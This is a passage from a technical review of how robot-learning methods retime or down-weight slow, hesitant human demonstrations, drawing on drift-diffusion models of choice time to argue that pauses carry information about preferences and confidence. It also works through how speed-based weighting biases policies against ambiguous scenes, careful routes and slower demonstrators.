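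The table shows the results for ACT on those two tasks, passing a cube between two arms and inserting one block into another.

| Training data | Cube: success (%) | Cube: steps | Insertion: success (%) | Insertion: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 72 | 291 | 21 | 452 |
| Everything twice as fast | 80 | 167 | 27 | 242 |
| Everything three times as fast | 47 | 126 | 7 | 163 |
| DemoSpeedup | 81 | 121 | 30 | 151 |

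Doubling the speed everywhere raised success almost as much as DemoSpeedup did, so most of that gain does not depend on estimating precision. Guo and colleagues suggest that a shorter task gives errors less chance to accumulate, and that each action is easier to learn when it covers more distance. The entropy estimate adds further speed. DemoSpeedup was about as fast as tripling the speed everywhere but did not lose accuracy.

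On a real two-armed robot, the ACT policy trained on retimed demonstrations put a pen in a cup in 24 of 30 attempts, at 8.3 seconds each. With the original timing, it succeeded in 16 of 30, at 19.5 seconds each. Slow recordings therefore don't have to produce a slow or unreliable policy.

### Two reasons for varied actions

Curation methods often treat varied actions in the same state as a defect, whereas DemoSpeedup treats them as a sign that precision doesn't matter. Actions can also vary because people faced a real choice, and entropy doesn't distinguish that from carelessness.

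Suppose people place the cup around a single spot with a standard deviation of half a centimetre. If their placements become twice as scattered, the probability density halves and covers twice the width. The same happens if they split evenly between two separate spots and stay just as accurate at each. Entropy depends only on the densities, so it rises by the same amount in both cases (one bit, in its standard form), however far apart the spots are. But only the people in the first case have become less careful. If the entropy is high enough for a "casual" label, the robot will move at four times the recorded speed in both cases.

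The estimate also depends on what the first policy has learned. A diffusion policy trained on sparse data can fail to reproduce the alternative actions in the demonstrations, as in Chew Chia and colleagues' test. If that happens at the shelf, the choice looks predictable, and DemoSpeedup treats the moment as one that needs precision. It then speeds up the placement less because the policy missed the alternatives, not because it detected a need for care.

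A policy's actions may also vary because it has learned the task poorly. Kim, Pahk and colleagues (2025) report in *ESPADA* that random object positions raised the entropy of the policy's actions as the gripper approached and grasped an object, so DemoSpeedup labelled parts of the grasp as casual. They also describe the opposite error, in which DemoSpeedup keeps a repetitive approach slow because its entropy is low, even though the approach needs no precision.

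### Marking the delicate parts in other ways

*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the shape of the path instead of entropy. A program approximates each demonstration with straight lines between waypoints, which lie closer together where the motion is complicated. The program marks actions as critical where waypoints cluster in space. The policy learns to predict this mark along with each action, and the robot uses a slow setting for critical actions and a fast one for the rest. A simpler version marks an action as critical if the gripper is opening or closing.

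SAIL keeps the recorded timing and changes only how fast the robot carries out the learned actions. On robomimic's Can task, it finished 3.2 times as fast as the demonstrations and succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for an ordinary diffusion policy. On Square, which needs more precision, it finished only 1.18 times as fast and succeeded 86 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the diffusion policy.

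Speed also changes the physics. In the Can task, a fast arm sometimes threw the can out of the workspace, so a demonstrator's slowness can matter even when the path is simple.

Gripper events don't mark all of the careful work. In block insertion, the gripper holds the block throughout the alignment, so it doesn't open or close. Guo and colleagues tested a related rule that protected a fixed period around each new contact. It succeeded less often than DemoSpeedup in all four comparisons, and they point out that contact doesn't change again while one block slides into the other.

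ESPADA instead labels segments by what is happening in the scene. For one demonstration of each task, a program tracks the gripper and the objects in the video and estimates the distances between them. A vision-language model describes the scene, and a large language model uses the description and the distances to label each segment as precision or casual. Dynamic time warping then matches the other demonstrations of the same task to this one and transfers the labels. The speed-up works as in DemoSpeedup.

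Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on five real tasks, with precision segments at twice the original speed and casual segments at four times that speed. The table gives average success rates, with the speed-up in brackets.

| Policy | Original speed | DemoSpeedup | ESPADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 76.3% | 36.0% (2.59×) | 90.0% (2.26×) |
| Diffusion | 38.0% | 69.7% (2.52×) | 82.3% (2.59×) |

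With ACT, three tasks account for 50 of the 54 points by which ESPADA leads DemoSpeedup: handling kitchenware, folding cloth and picking packets from a conveyor belt. With the diffusion policy, cloth accounts for 8 of the 12.6 points, and the team had adapted ESPADA's distance measure to that task. ESPADA had no advantage in simulated household tasks, where it succeeded 73 per cent of the time with ACT, compared with 78 per cent for DemoSpeedup, and 60 per cent with diffusion, compared with 61. Using the meaning of the scene seems to help a great deal on some tasks and very little on others.

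Some tasks require a robot to stand still. In the conveyor task, the arm must wait after a packet comes into view until the packet reaches the right place. Kim and colleagues explain that the policy's actions vary widely during this wait, so DemoSpeedup labels the wait casual and the arm comes down too early. With ACT, DemoSpeedup succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts and ESPADA in 18. But DemoSpeedup doesn't always fail at conveyor tasks. In Guo and colleagues' own conveyor test, on a different robot, it raised ACT's success from 18 to 21 out of 30.

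### Learning how fast people move along a path

In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) learn the pace from other people, using two large datasets. In DROID, operators controlled a robot arm remotely. In FastUMI-100K, people carried a handheld gripper with no robot arm attached.

Their program divides each path into intervals of 2 centimetres, counting rotation and gripper movement as distance too. A neural network receives 16 intervals at a time, with images from the wrist camera, the task instruction and a label for the type of recording. It predicts a range of likely speeds $v$ for each interval. Adding up the time each interval takes gives a new clock,

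$$\hat t(s)=\int_0^s\frac{ds'}{\hat v(s')},$$

where $\hat v$ is usually the median predicted speed.

To find out how fast someone with a handheld gripper would follow a teleoperated path, the team can't simply switch the label, because the images show which device was in use. They therefore compare the network's outputs $f$ for the two labels without images, and add the difference to the output with images $I$:

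$$\tilde f=f(\text{teleoperated},I)+\lambda\,[\,f(\text{handheld},\varnothing)-f(\text{teleoperated},\varnothing)\,].$$

The setting $\lambda$ determines how much of the difference to add, and was 1 for DROID.

The median prediction, made with each dataset's own label, explained 94 per cent of the variation in log speed within DROID episodes and 92 per cent within FastUMI-100K episodes. Most changes of pace are therefore predictable from the path, the images and the instruction. This is evidence against the idea that demonstrators slow down mainly because they lack skill at that moment.

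However, the test used new episodes but not necessarily new operators, and an unsteady path could reveal a beginner. A high figure also doesn't rule out deliberation, because if most people pause where there are two good spots, the network can learn to predict the pause. Only unusual pauses would fall into the remaining 6 per cent.

### How much of the slowness comes from the device

Switching the label partly separates the device's effect from the task's. Speeds in the table are relative to the typical speed in transit, defined as more than 16 centimetres from anywhere the gripper opens or closes. The last two columns apply the handheld pace to the DROID paths.

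| Distance from gripper event | DROID, recorded | FastUMI-100K, recorded | DROID at handheld pace | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 cm | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.57× |
| 6–10 cm | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 1.39× |
| 12–16 cm | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.32× |
| Transit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.28× |

People slow down near a grasp whether they use a handheld device or control a robot remotely, presumably because grasping needs precision, but they slow down more with remote control. At the handheld pace, the robot arm would move 1.57 times as fast near a grasp or release and 1.28 times as fast in transit. Part of the apparent hesitation near an object therefore seems to come from the remote control, although most of the relative slowdown remains at the handheld pace.

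Guo and colleagues give reasons why this would happen. Operators often lack a clear view of the scene and can't feel what the gripper touches, the robot's body differs from theirs, and the equipment lags. Guo and colleagues also observed that even people with more than 100 hours of practice could not move the robot arms as fluently as their own hands. The joystick times from Vanc and colleagues' cable-wrapping test are consistent with this observation.

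The exact ratios are less certain. The two datasets involve different people and tasks, as well as different devices. The estimate also depends on how the program treats small tracking errors. When Moon and colleagues left out a step that smooths these errors, the overall speed-up rose from 1.28 to 1.56.

### Keeping everyone compared with keeping the fastest

Moon and colleagues also compared retiming with keeping only the quickest recordings. They collected 412 handheld demonstrations of stacking three cups and 242 of folding a towel. They trained one policy on all the demonstrations as recorded, a second on the shortest quarter, and a third on all of them retimed to the pace of the shortest quarter. The last row shows the retimed policy at a faster setting that it also learned. Each policy had 30 attempts per task.

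| Training data | Cups: successes | Cups: seconds | Towel: successes | Towel: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, original timing | 29 | 6.02 | 29 | 5.52 |
| Shortest quarter | 9 | 7.14 | 18 | 5.41 |
| All, retimed | 29 | 4.40 | 29 | 5.38 |
| All, retimed, faster setting | 29 | 3.50 | 29 | 4.20 |

Keeping only the fastest demonstrations made the robot much less reliable, and on the cups it was also slower when it succeeded. The shortest quarter contained only 16 per cent of the recorded frames for each of these tasks, so much of the damage may come from having less data. Training a policy on a random quarter of the demonstrations would have shown how much of it did.

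The DROID experiment suggests that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. The fastest 16,609 of its 74,546 episodes moved at 1.5 times the average pace. In simulation, a policy trained only on them moved 1.07 times as fast as one trained on all the episodes, and succeeded no more often. The policy trained on retimed data beat uniform acceleration by an average of 4.9 points at matching speeds.

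Retiming also changes how smooth a recording appears. On 2,000 DROID episodes, it raised the average SPARC score from −3.91 to −3.09, while speeding the episodes up uniformly to the same duration only raised it to −3.87. Neither method changed the paths. A demonstration can therefore get a poor score on a speed-based measure of smoothness because of timing that a program could repair.

### Removing idle frames

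Current training pipelines also change the timing more bluntly, by deleting moments when the robot is still. Physical Intelligence's published training code, openpi, does this by default for the DROID dataset. According to its documentation, DROID contains many idle time steps, partly because of the virtual-reality interface, and filtering them out can improve the policy. With such an interface, an operator can pause the robot for reasons unrelated to the task, for instance by releasing the button to reposition a hand.

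The filter removes a time step if the actions that follow it are largely idle. According to a comment in the openpi code, this keeps the policy from getting stuck and repeating stationary actions, the same problem that the forty near-identical frames above the shelf could cause. The filter also discards any movement between idle periods that lasts less than 16 frames, or about a second. If the person with the cup pauses, shifts briefly towards the right-hand spot, pauses again and then goes left, the filter would probably delete the shift as well as the pauses.

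Some idle frames should be deleted. The model card for *bussing-pi05-droid* (2026), a policy for clearing tables, reports that the operator waited an average of seven seconds before touching the controller. Those frames trained the arm to stand still in front of a table that was ready to clear, so the developer cut them. Applying the same rule everywhere is risky, because a filter that removed the wait at the conveyor belt would leave that task's policy with few examples of waiting for a packet.

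### What happens to the pause above the shelf

Each method treats the two-second pause before the choice differently. The table applies their rules to it.

| Method | Effect on the pause |
|---|---|
| DFL-TORO | Removes it, unless the teacher slows that part down again |
| DemoSpeedup | Shortens it to one second if the policy's actions there are predictable, or half a second if they vary |
| SAIL | Leaves it in the training data, but the robot carries out any pause it has learned more quickly |
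| ESPADA | Shortens it to one second if the language model labels it precision, or half a second if casual |
| Learned speed prior | Gives it no time of its own |
| openpi idle filter | Deletes most of its frames |

DemoSpeedup may well treat two parts of the pause differently. While the person stands still, the next action is easy to predict. Just before the cup moves, the policy's actions vary because some recordings continue to the left and others to the right, so the method may speed up this moment of choice the most.

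The learned speed prior can partly preserve a pause that many people share, because its training data includes waiting time in the speed of each 2-centimetre interval. At 20 centimetres per second, an interval takes a tenth of a second. A two-second wait raises that to 2.1 seconds, an average of about one centimetre per second. If well over half of the handheld demonstrators paused there, the median prediction would be slow, and the retimed arm would move slowly through the interval instead of stopping. If only a third paused, the median would fall among the speeds of those who did not.

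Retiming is safer than dropping whole demonstrations for teaching the robot which spot to choose, because it keeps the right-hand placements even if people tend to hesitate before making them. But retiming can make the recordings of a person who hesitated and one who didn't look the same, which removes any sign of doubt in the pause. A team can avoid this loss by storing the original timestamps with the retimed data.

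## Hesitation as evidence of doubt and weak preference

Fluency scores count pauses as flaws, and retiming shortens or deletes them. Psychologists and economists have long used the time a person takes to choose as data. In their experiments, people usually choose more slowly when they like two options almost equally or can't tell which one is right. If the same holds for demonstrations, the two-second pause above the shelf contains information about the right-hand spot, even though the demonstrator put the cup on the left.

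### The drift-diffusion model

Most of this work relies on the drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff proposed in 1978. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) calls it the dominant model of choice and response time in psychology and neuroscience. It describes a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts towards one option at an average rate $v$, while random noise of strength $s$ pushes it up and down. The person chooses the left-hand spot when the total reaches $+a$ and the right-hand spot when it reaches $-a$. The chance of going left and the mean decision time are then

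$$P(\text{left})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av/s^2}},\qquad \mathbb E[t]=\frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right).$$

In a free choice, $v$ is how much more the person likes the left-hand spot than the right. In a judgement with a right answer, it is how clearly the evidence points to that answer. If $v$ is zero, the person goes left half the time and takes $a^2/s^2$ on average. Doubling $v$, $a$ and $s$ together doesn't change the result of either formula, so researchers usually set $s$ to 1. The table also uses $s = 1$, with times in seconds.

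| Person | Drift $v$ | Boundary $a$ | Chooses the preferred spot | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Nearly indifferent | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Strong preference, cautious | 2 | 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 |
| Nearly indifferent, careless | 0.2 | 0.5 | 55% | 0.25 |

Of the first two people, the slower one hardly minds which spot the cup goes to. But the cautious person is just as slow and almost never wavers, and the fastest of the four barely has a preference. The model also allows for *non-decision time*, the time a person needs to take in the scene and start moving. Someone with a strong preference who needs an extra half-second to start would also look nearly indifferent.

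A pause is good evidence of a weak preference only when the analyst already knows how cautious the person is. In the model, if the person's boundary, which represents caution, is known to be 1, a two-second decision is about 14 times as likely with a weak preference (a drift of 0.2) as with a strong one (a drift of 2). If the person with the strong preference might instead have a boundary of 2, the ratio falls to about 1.3.

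Repeated choices can supply that knowledge. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, can't distinguish a precise person with a weak preference from a careless person with a strong one if both go left 70 per cent of the time. In the drift-diffusion model, a 70/30 split fixes the product of the boundary $a$ and the drift $v$ at 0.42, and the mean decision time then determines each of them. A mean of half a second gives a boundary of 0.73 and a drift of 0.58, while a mean of two seconds gives 1.46 and 0.29. The slower person is therefore twice as careful and has half the preference, as long as both people have the same noise $s$.

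### What choice times add to choices

A person who goes left six times out of ten may still like the right-hand spot better on average. They might slightly prefer the left on six attempts and strongly prefer the right on the other four. An analyst can't rule this out from choices alone without assuming something about the shape of the variation between attempts.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, proved that response times can replace that assumption, provided that people choose faster when their preference at that moment is stronger. To infer a preference for the left, the person must have gone left at least as often as right within every time limit. Suppose the six left-hand placements took three seconds each and the four right-hand ones took one second each. Within two seconds there are four right-hand placements and no left-hand ones, so the condition fails and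 the left-hand majority does not show a preference for the left. If the left-hand placements had been the quick ones, the condition would hold. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also showed that standard drift-diffusion models always produce data that satisfy it. If the variation is symmetrical, response times can also reveal preferences between pairs of options that are missing from the data.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) turns the drift-diffusion model into a practical estimator. It counts each choice of one option as $+1$ and each choice of the other as $-1$, and divides the average choice $c$ by the average decision time:

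$$\frac{\mathbb E[c]}{\mathbb E[t]}=\frac{v}{a}.$$

The person with a strong preference in the first row of the table gets $0.96/0.48=2$, and the nearly indifferent one gets $0.2/0.99=0.2$. A linear regression then relates these ratios to the features of the options, so answers about one pair help predict answers about another. The ratio is enough to rank options for one person, because that person's $a$ doesn't change. It is less suitable for comparing people, since the cautious person with a drift of 2 gets only 1.

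The tests used three existing datasets of human choices and response times. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant's data, then simulated an algorithm that had limited time to find that person's favourite option. The algorithm consistently picked the wrong option less often when it used response times as well as choices than when it used choices alone. However, the fitted model generated the simulated people's responses, so the tests show how much response times help if the model is right.

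Decision times helped mostly with strong preferences, rather than the weak ones that hesitation might reveal. When someone nearly always picks the same option, their choices reveal little about how much they like it, and their speed provides some of that missing information. Someone who is nearly indifferent switches between the options, which already reveals the weak preference, so their slow decisions added little. If one person placed the cup on the shelf fifty times, the split between left and right would probably be more informative than the pauses. But a robot dataset often contains only one demonstration from any particular arrangement of objects, so there is no switching to observe and the pause may be the only clue.

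Later work applies the same idea to reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two outputs a person will prefer. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the idea from linear formulas to neural networks, and its training loss is designed so that small errors in the response-time model don't bias the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response time as a rough sign of how strong each preference is.

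*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives each labeller a separate drift, which is relevant to mixed groups of demonstrators. Suppose half of one group strongly prefers the left-hand spot and half strongly prefers the right, with drifts of 2 and −2 and a boundary of 1. In a second group, nobody has a preference. Both groups split evenly between the spots, so they can't be distinguished by counting placements. The first group takes 0.48 seconds on average, and the second takes 1 second. A fluency score would rank the first group's data higher, even though it is the second group's members who would accept either spot.

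*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adapt to a new person's reward from that person's choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation. But its version of the drift-diffusion model sets everyone's boundaries at plus and minus one half. This assumes that all people are equally cautious, which is the riskiest assumption for someone curating demonstrations to make.

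### How observers interpret a pause

People make a similar inference from each other's pauses without any training. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, showed participants videos of someone looking at two bowls and taking an item from one after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. The 415 participants whose answers they analysed rated how much the person preferred the chosen item, from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strongly). Each extra second lowered the rating by 2.9 points, from about 36 after three seconds to about 19 after nine. Roughly one participant in ten ignored the time and always gave the highest rating.

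A second experiment, with 478 people, tested whether observers could use timing to predict a choice they had never seen. In one condition, a person picked A over B in three seconds and A over C in nine. The choices alone don't show whether the person would take B or C, but the slower one suggests that C came closer to A. Participants leaned towards C by 8 points, on a scale where 50 meant near-certainty. They leaned by 14.5 points when the person had picked B over A quickly and C over A slowly, and by 22 to 25 points when the choices alone determined the order.

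The same reasoning could help a robot choose a fallback. Suppose a person puts the cup on the left at once when the only other free spot is on a higher shelf, but pauses first when the only other free spot is on the right. The person never uses either alternative, so a policy trained only on the placements has no basis for ranking the two. The timing suggests that the right-hand spot is the better second choice.

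Gates and colleagues then told participants whether the person choosing was careful or careless. In the drift-diffusion model, a quick choice is especially good evidence of a strong preference when the person is careful. In three versions of the experiment, with about 480 people each, participants inferred stronger preferences when the choice was quick and when the person was careful. The extra effect expected when a careful person chose quickly was small in one version and not significant in the other two. People therefore take caution into account, though perhaps not in the way the model predicts. The videos may have obscured the effect, because the person in them looked focused even when the text described them as careless.

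The delays in these videos were fixed, so the videos show how people interpret a pause but not whether they interpret it correctly. Better evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment in which people watched "dictators", players who decide alone how to share money. Scimex's *We can guess the choices of others* reports that observers learned the dictators' preferences from the options and decision times alone, but did best when they could also see the decisions.

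### Confidence in the movement itself

Doubt can also slow the hand after it has started to move. In *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012) asked people which of two briefly shown images contained a pattern that stood out. Participants answered by picking up a marble and putting it in a left or right hole, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A program adjusted the difficulty throughout so that each participant was right about 71 per cent of the time.

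The 13 people in the analysis started later and moved more slowly when they were less confident, although nobody had told them how fast to move. Their confidence was more closely related to when the marble reached the hole than to when the hand set off. People who were less confident on average also tended to be slower on average. A score that compares demonstrators by speed may therefore partly rank them by how confident they feel.

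The same 13 people then watched 390 clips of two others doing the task. Each clip began 0.3 seconds before the hand moved, which removed nearly all of the thinking time. Twelve of the 13 gave significantly lower confidence ratings to slower movements, and their ratings correlated with the actors' own. The ratings also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but not as well as the actors' ratings did.

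Observers seemed to judge the clips against their own speed. Ten of them rated the actors as more confident than themselves, and eight of these moved more slowly than the actors. The other three rated the actors as less confident, and all three moved faster. If this carries over to labelling, a labeller who moves quickly would see doubt in demonstrations that a slower one finds normal, and this could distort any weights based on human ratings. *Linking differences in action perception with differences in action execution* repeated the viewing task with 69 people, including patients with movement disorders. All of them adjusted their estimates of confidence to the speed of the movement.

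*The expression of decision and learning variables in movement patterns* links confidence to pausing and how directly the hand moves, as well as to speed. These links were stronger on the way to the chosen target than on the way back to the starting point, when there was nothing left to choose, so the features seem to reflect the decision more than a person's general way of moving.

Fluency scores, too, measure speed, pauses and directness. They may therefore measure confidence reasonably well, at least in simple tasks, but measure skill poorly. In the marble experiment, for example, speed varied between trials even though the same hand was moving the same marble.

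### Changing course during a reach

Doubt sometimes changes the direction of a movement as well as its speed. In *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009), three people each completed 1,500 test trials in which they watched a cloud of dots and judged whether it was drifting left or right. They answered by moving a handle to one of two targets 20 centimetres away. The dots vanished as soon as the handle left its starting position, so they saw nothing new during the movement. Even so, on some trials the hand set off towards one target and then curved round to the other.

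Most of these reversals corrected a mistake, and all three people were more accurate at the end of the reach than at the beginning. Resulaj and colleagues attribute this to the delay of 0.3 to 0.4 seconds between seeing something and acting on it. When the running total crosses a boundary and the hand starts to move, the total doesn't yet include the last few glimpses of the dots. If those glimpses point strongly the other way, they can move the total back to a second boundary, where the person changes course. The formulas for the first decision are the same two that open this section.

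On these trials, a score that penalises turns, as TED does, would rank a corrected error below an uncorrected one. A reversal above the shelf could be a similar correction, since the person may have noticed on the way that the cup would stand too close to the edge on the right.

Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, found that people could change their minds even when no further evidence arrived after the first decision, and that most of these changes followed a slow start. A long pause and a later change of direction may therefore come from the same uncertainty, although a fluency score would count them as two faults. Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues, in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, argue that people revise their confidence and their choice by the same process.

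### When a flawed demonstrator reveals more

An imperfect demonstrator can be more informative than the best one when a robot is trying to infer what a person wants, although curation usually starts from the opposite assumption. Someone who always takes the better option behaves the same way whether it is slightly better or much better. Someone who chooses a little randomly might take it 60 per cent of the time in the first case and 98 per cent in the second, so the robot can estimate the size of the difference from how often they make mistakes.

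Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of bias, such as optimism, short-sightedness and random choice. They placed each simulated person in 20 small artificial decision problems with 64 possible rewards, and calculated how much probability a robot should give to the true reward after watching. When the robot knew the bias and saw 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight biases had at least one setting that made the person's behaviour more informative about the reward than a perfectly rational person's.

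In a driving simulation, a robot watched a car merge into traffic and had to infer which of four rewards the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so watching them gave the robot an error score of 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 it would get by guessing among the four. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead drove worse, but their reward was easier to infer because those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged. Watching them lowered the score to 0.690, which corresponds to giving the true reward a probability of about one half.

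The benefit depended on modelling the bias. When the robot wrongly assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. It didn't need a perfect model to avoid this, since in many cases assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming noise.

A method that treats every pause as noise risks a similar error, because people systematically hesitate more when their options are close in value. This is only an analogy. The simulated people in this study took one action per step and never stopped to think, so the results don't show how much a robot could gain from a correct model of hesitation. Chan and colleagues say that benefiting from irrationality requires precise models of the person.

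### From a reach to a robot arm

In a laboratory task, the decision clearly begins when the images or dots appear on a screen. But a person placing a cup on a shelf can see both free spots before picking it up. They may decide while moving their arm and reach the shelf with no need to pause. Others may decide once, in their first demonstration, and repeat the same placement fifty times out of habit. The lack of a pause is therefore weak evidence of a strong preference. Pauses may also be most informative in a person's earliest demonstrations, which look clumsiest.

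The estimators also depend on a stable non-decision time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* assumes that this time is constant for each person and finds that not knowing its value makes little difference. With a remote-controlled arm, non-decision time can vary by seconds. A person with a strong preference might decide in half a second, then take another second and a half to reposition a hand on the controller. Someone who can't choose could produce the same two-second pause. Moon and colleagues found that remote control slows people most near objects, and many choices also happen there.

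The controller may change how confidence looks in other ways. People in the marble experiment moved an object by hand, so doubt could directly affect its speed. With a 3D mouse, a hesitant person might push less far, or push just as far but stop more often. The response could differ between people and devices, so a relationship measured in the marble experiment needs to be checked again for each type of controller.

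Changing course with a robot arm takes more time and effort than it does in a reach that lasts half a second. Resulaj and colleagues expect people to take longer over the first decision when reversing it would be difficult. When they asked two participants to respond more slowly, the first decisions became more accurate and reversals became rarer. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* reports that effort affects such changes. Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021), in *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, pushed people's arms mechanically during a reach and found that changes of mind depend on the state of the motor system. With a slow arm, the same doubt might therefore appear less often as a turn and more often as a pause, which a score such as TED would miss because it hardly responds to pauses.

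In the drift-diffusion model, a slow choice also doesn't show what the doubt is about. The drift depends only on the difference between two options, so it is close to zero when both spots are equally good, when both are equally bad, and when the person can't see well enough to tell. The preference experiments mostly involve options that people like to different degrees, and the marble and dot experiments involve judgements with a right answer, but both kinds lead to slow choices. When an operator hesitates above the shelf, though, the three cases call for different responses: accepting either spot, looking for a third one, or giving the operator a better view.

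## What is lost when hesitant demonstrations count for less

The effect of down-weighting hesitant demonstrations depends on why people hesitated. Suppose a team gives a demonstration that lasts $T$ seconds the weight

$$w=e^{-T/5}.$$

A 20-second demonstration then counts about a seventh as much as a 10-second one. The gap is wider in Kulkarni and colleagues' smoothness weights, which are about ten times higher for smooth demonstrations than for rough ones.

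With plenty of data, and a policy flexible enough to reproduce the proportions in it, training on weighted demonstrations gives

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{p(a\mid s)\,\bar w(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid s)\,\bar w(s,a')},$$

where $p(a\mid s)$ is the share of demonstrators who took action $a$ in state $s$ and $\bar w(s,a)$ is the average weight of their demonstrations. If the average weight is the same for every action in a state, it cancels. If it differs, the policy is biased towards the faster action. The table applies the rule to four sets of 100 demonstrations, and compares it with a filter that keeps the faster half.

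| Hesitation depends on | Example | Original share | Weighted share | Share after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The situation | 20 ambiguous demonstrations of 20 s, 80 clear ones of 10 s | 20% ambiguous | 3% | 0% |
| The action | 60 by a careful 15 s route, 40 by a direct 10 s route | 60% careful | 36% | 20% |
| The person | One person in five takes 20 s, the others 10 s | 20% from the slow person | 3% | 0% |
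| Motor noise | 50 unsteady demonstrations of 20 s, 50 steady ones of 10 s | 50% unsteady | 12% | 0% |

### When the situation makes everyone slow

Suppose both spots on the shelf are free in 20 of the 100 demonstrations and only one is free in the other 80. Everyone takes longer when there is a choice, whichever spot they pick. Left and right placements then have the same weight, so the policy should still learn the original split between them. The cost is in coverage, because the scenes with two free spots now make up only 3 per cent of the training weight. (If the loss adds up time steps, so that longer recordings count for more, their share falls from 33 to 6 per cent.)

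All 20 recordings are still in the data, so a large network with enough training might learn them anyway. But if the left-hand spot is the free one in most of the clear scenes, the network could also learn to always go left and still get almost everything right. The weighting makes the training penalty for this mistake about six times smaller. After filtering, the policy has no example of a scene with two free spots and has to extrapolate from the other scenes.

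Bedi suggests that similar gaps in coverage were one reason for the poor policies in the dropped-bowl test, where filters may have discarded good demonstrations along with defective ones. But Bedi didn't measure coverage.

Much real hesitation may be of this kind, since Moon and colleagues found that most changes of pace within an episode were predictable.

The weight cancels only if the policy can also observe what slowed people down. Suppose half the cups are full, and people take 15 seconds to carry a full cup level but 10 to carry an empty one. If the robot's cameras can't see into the cup, both kinds of demonstration appear to start from the same state. Weighting then cuts the influence of the full-cup demonstrations from 50 to 27 per cent, and the robot learns to carry most cups as if they were empty.

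### When one of the options takes longer

Suppose there are two routes to the shelf, a direct one over a laptop and a careful one around it. Six people in ten take the careful route. After weighting, the policy takes it only 36 per cent of the time, so a robot that always picks the most probable action switches to the direct route. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't help, because the policy just gets closer to the wrong proportion. The careful route keeps its majority only if at least 73 per cent of people choose it.

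Pauses have the same effect if they come before only one of the options. If people place the cup on the right 30 per cent of the time, and pause for two seconds only before doing so, weighting reduces the right-hand share to 22 per cent.

A team may welcome this bias if the longer route has no advantage, but the recordings may no longer show whether it has one. Suppose the direct route knocks the laptop over one time in four. If the team removes failed demonstrations before scoring the rest, as Kulkarni and colleagues assume it will, it also removes the evidence of why most people took the longer route. In the remaining recordings, both routes always work and the direct one is faster.

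### When one person is slower than the rest

If one of five demonstrators takes twice as long as the others, their share of the training weight falls from 20 to 3 per cent. If they always use the right-hand spot and everyone else uses the left, the robot will hardly ever go right. The loss grows with the length of the task, because the weight depends on the difference in seconds, not the ratio. When the others take 20 seconds and the slow demonstrator takes 40, the slow demonstrator's share is below half a per cent.

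Whatever makes someone slow at demonstrating a task may also affect what they want the robot to do. Someone with limited reach may move the robot cautiously and also want the cup near the front of the shelf. In a pool of demonstrations from many households, weighting by speed would give less weight to that preference, and the robot would put the cup where faster demonstrators want it, even for the people who most need it within reach.

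Robot studies often recruit young people with technical training. Li and colleagues tested 12 university students, aged 19 to 29, all in computer science or engineering. Even these students needed longer to feel confident with remote control than with hand guiding, so a team's choice of method also affects how slow its newer demonstrators look.

In a study by Sojib and colleagues, five older adults taught a robot to open a microwave. Four were 79, 80, 84 and 86, and the fifth did not give an age. To show how expert and non-expert motion differ, the researchers compare one author's recording with an older participant's. They list prolonged pauses, jerk and oscillation among the faults of non-experts. Their introduction also mentions robots for people with disabilities, but they report no results for this group.

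Lay users can be so slow that weighting demonstrations by duration effectively deletes theirs. Sojib and colleagues allowed the robot 1,200 steps for the Can task, compared with 500 in the robomimic version, because of the longest demonstrations in Layman2, the non-expert dataset they used. At robomimic's 20 steps per second, 1,200 steps take a minute. A one-minute demonstration would get about a forty-thousandth of the weight of a typical 7-second one by robomimic's better operators.

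Novices get faster partly because they settle on one way of doing the task, so weighting a novice's recordings by speed favours that way over the alternatives the novice tried first.

### When the slowness is only unsteadiness

Sometimes hesitation reflects only poor control, not the scene, the choice or what the person wants, and the method then works as intended. Suppose everyone aims at the same correct action, but the slow half of the demonstrations has larger random errors. With the weights in the table, the weighted average of the recorded actions estimates the correct action better than an unweighted average does when the slow half has more than about 2.2 times the variance of the fast half. At nine times the variance, weighting cuts the expected squared error by nearly two-thirds and does almost as well as the best possible weights.

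A real dataset probably contains all four kinds of hesitation. No published experiment appears to vary demonstrator skill and scene ambiguity independently and then measure the policy in the ambiguous scenes, though a small one could have gone unnoticed. The percentages in the table are calculated from the formula, and nobody seems to have measured the actual losses.

### Slips and recoveries

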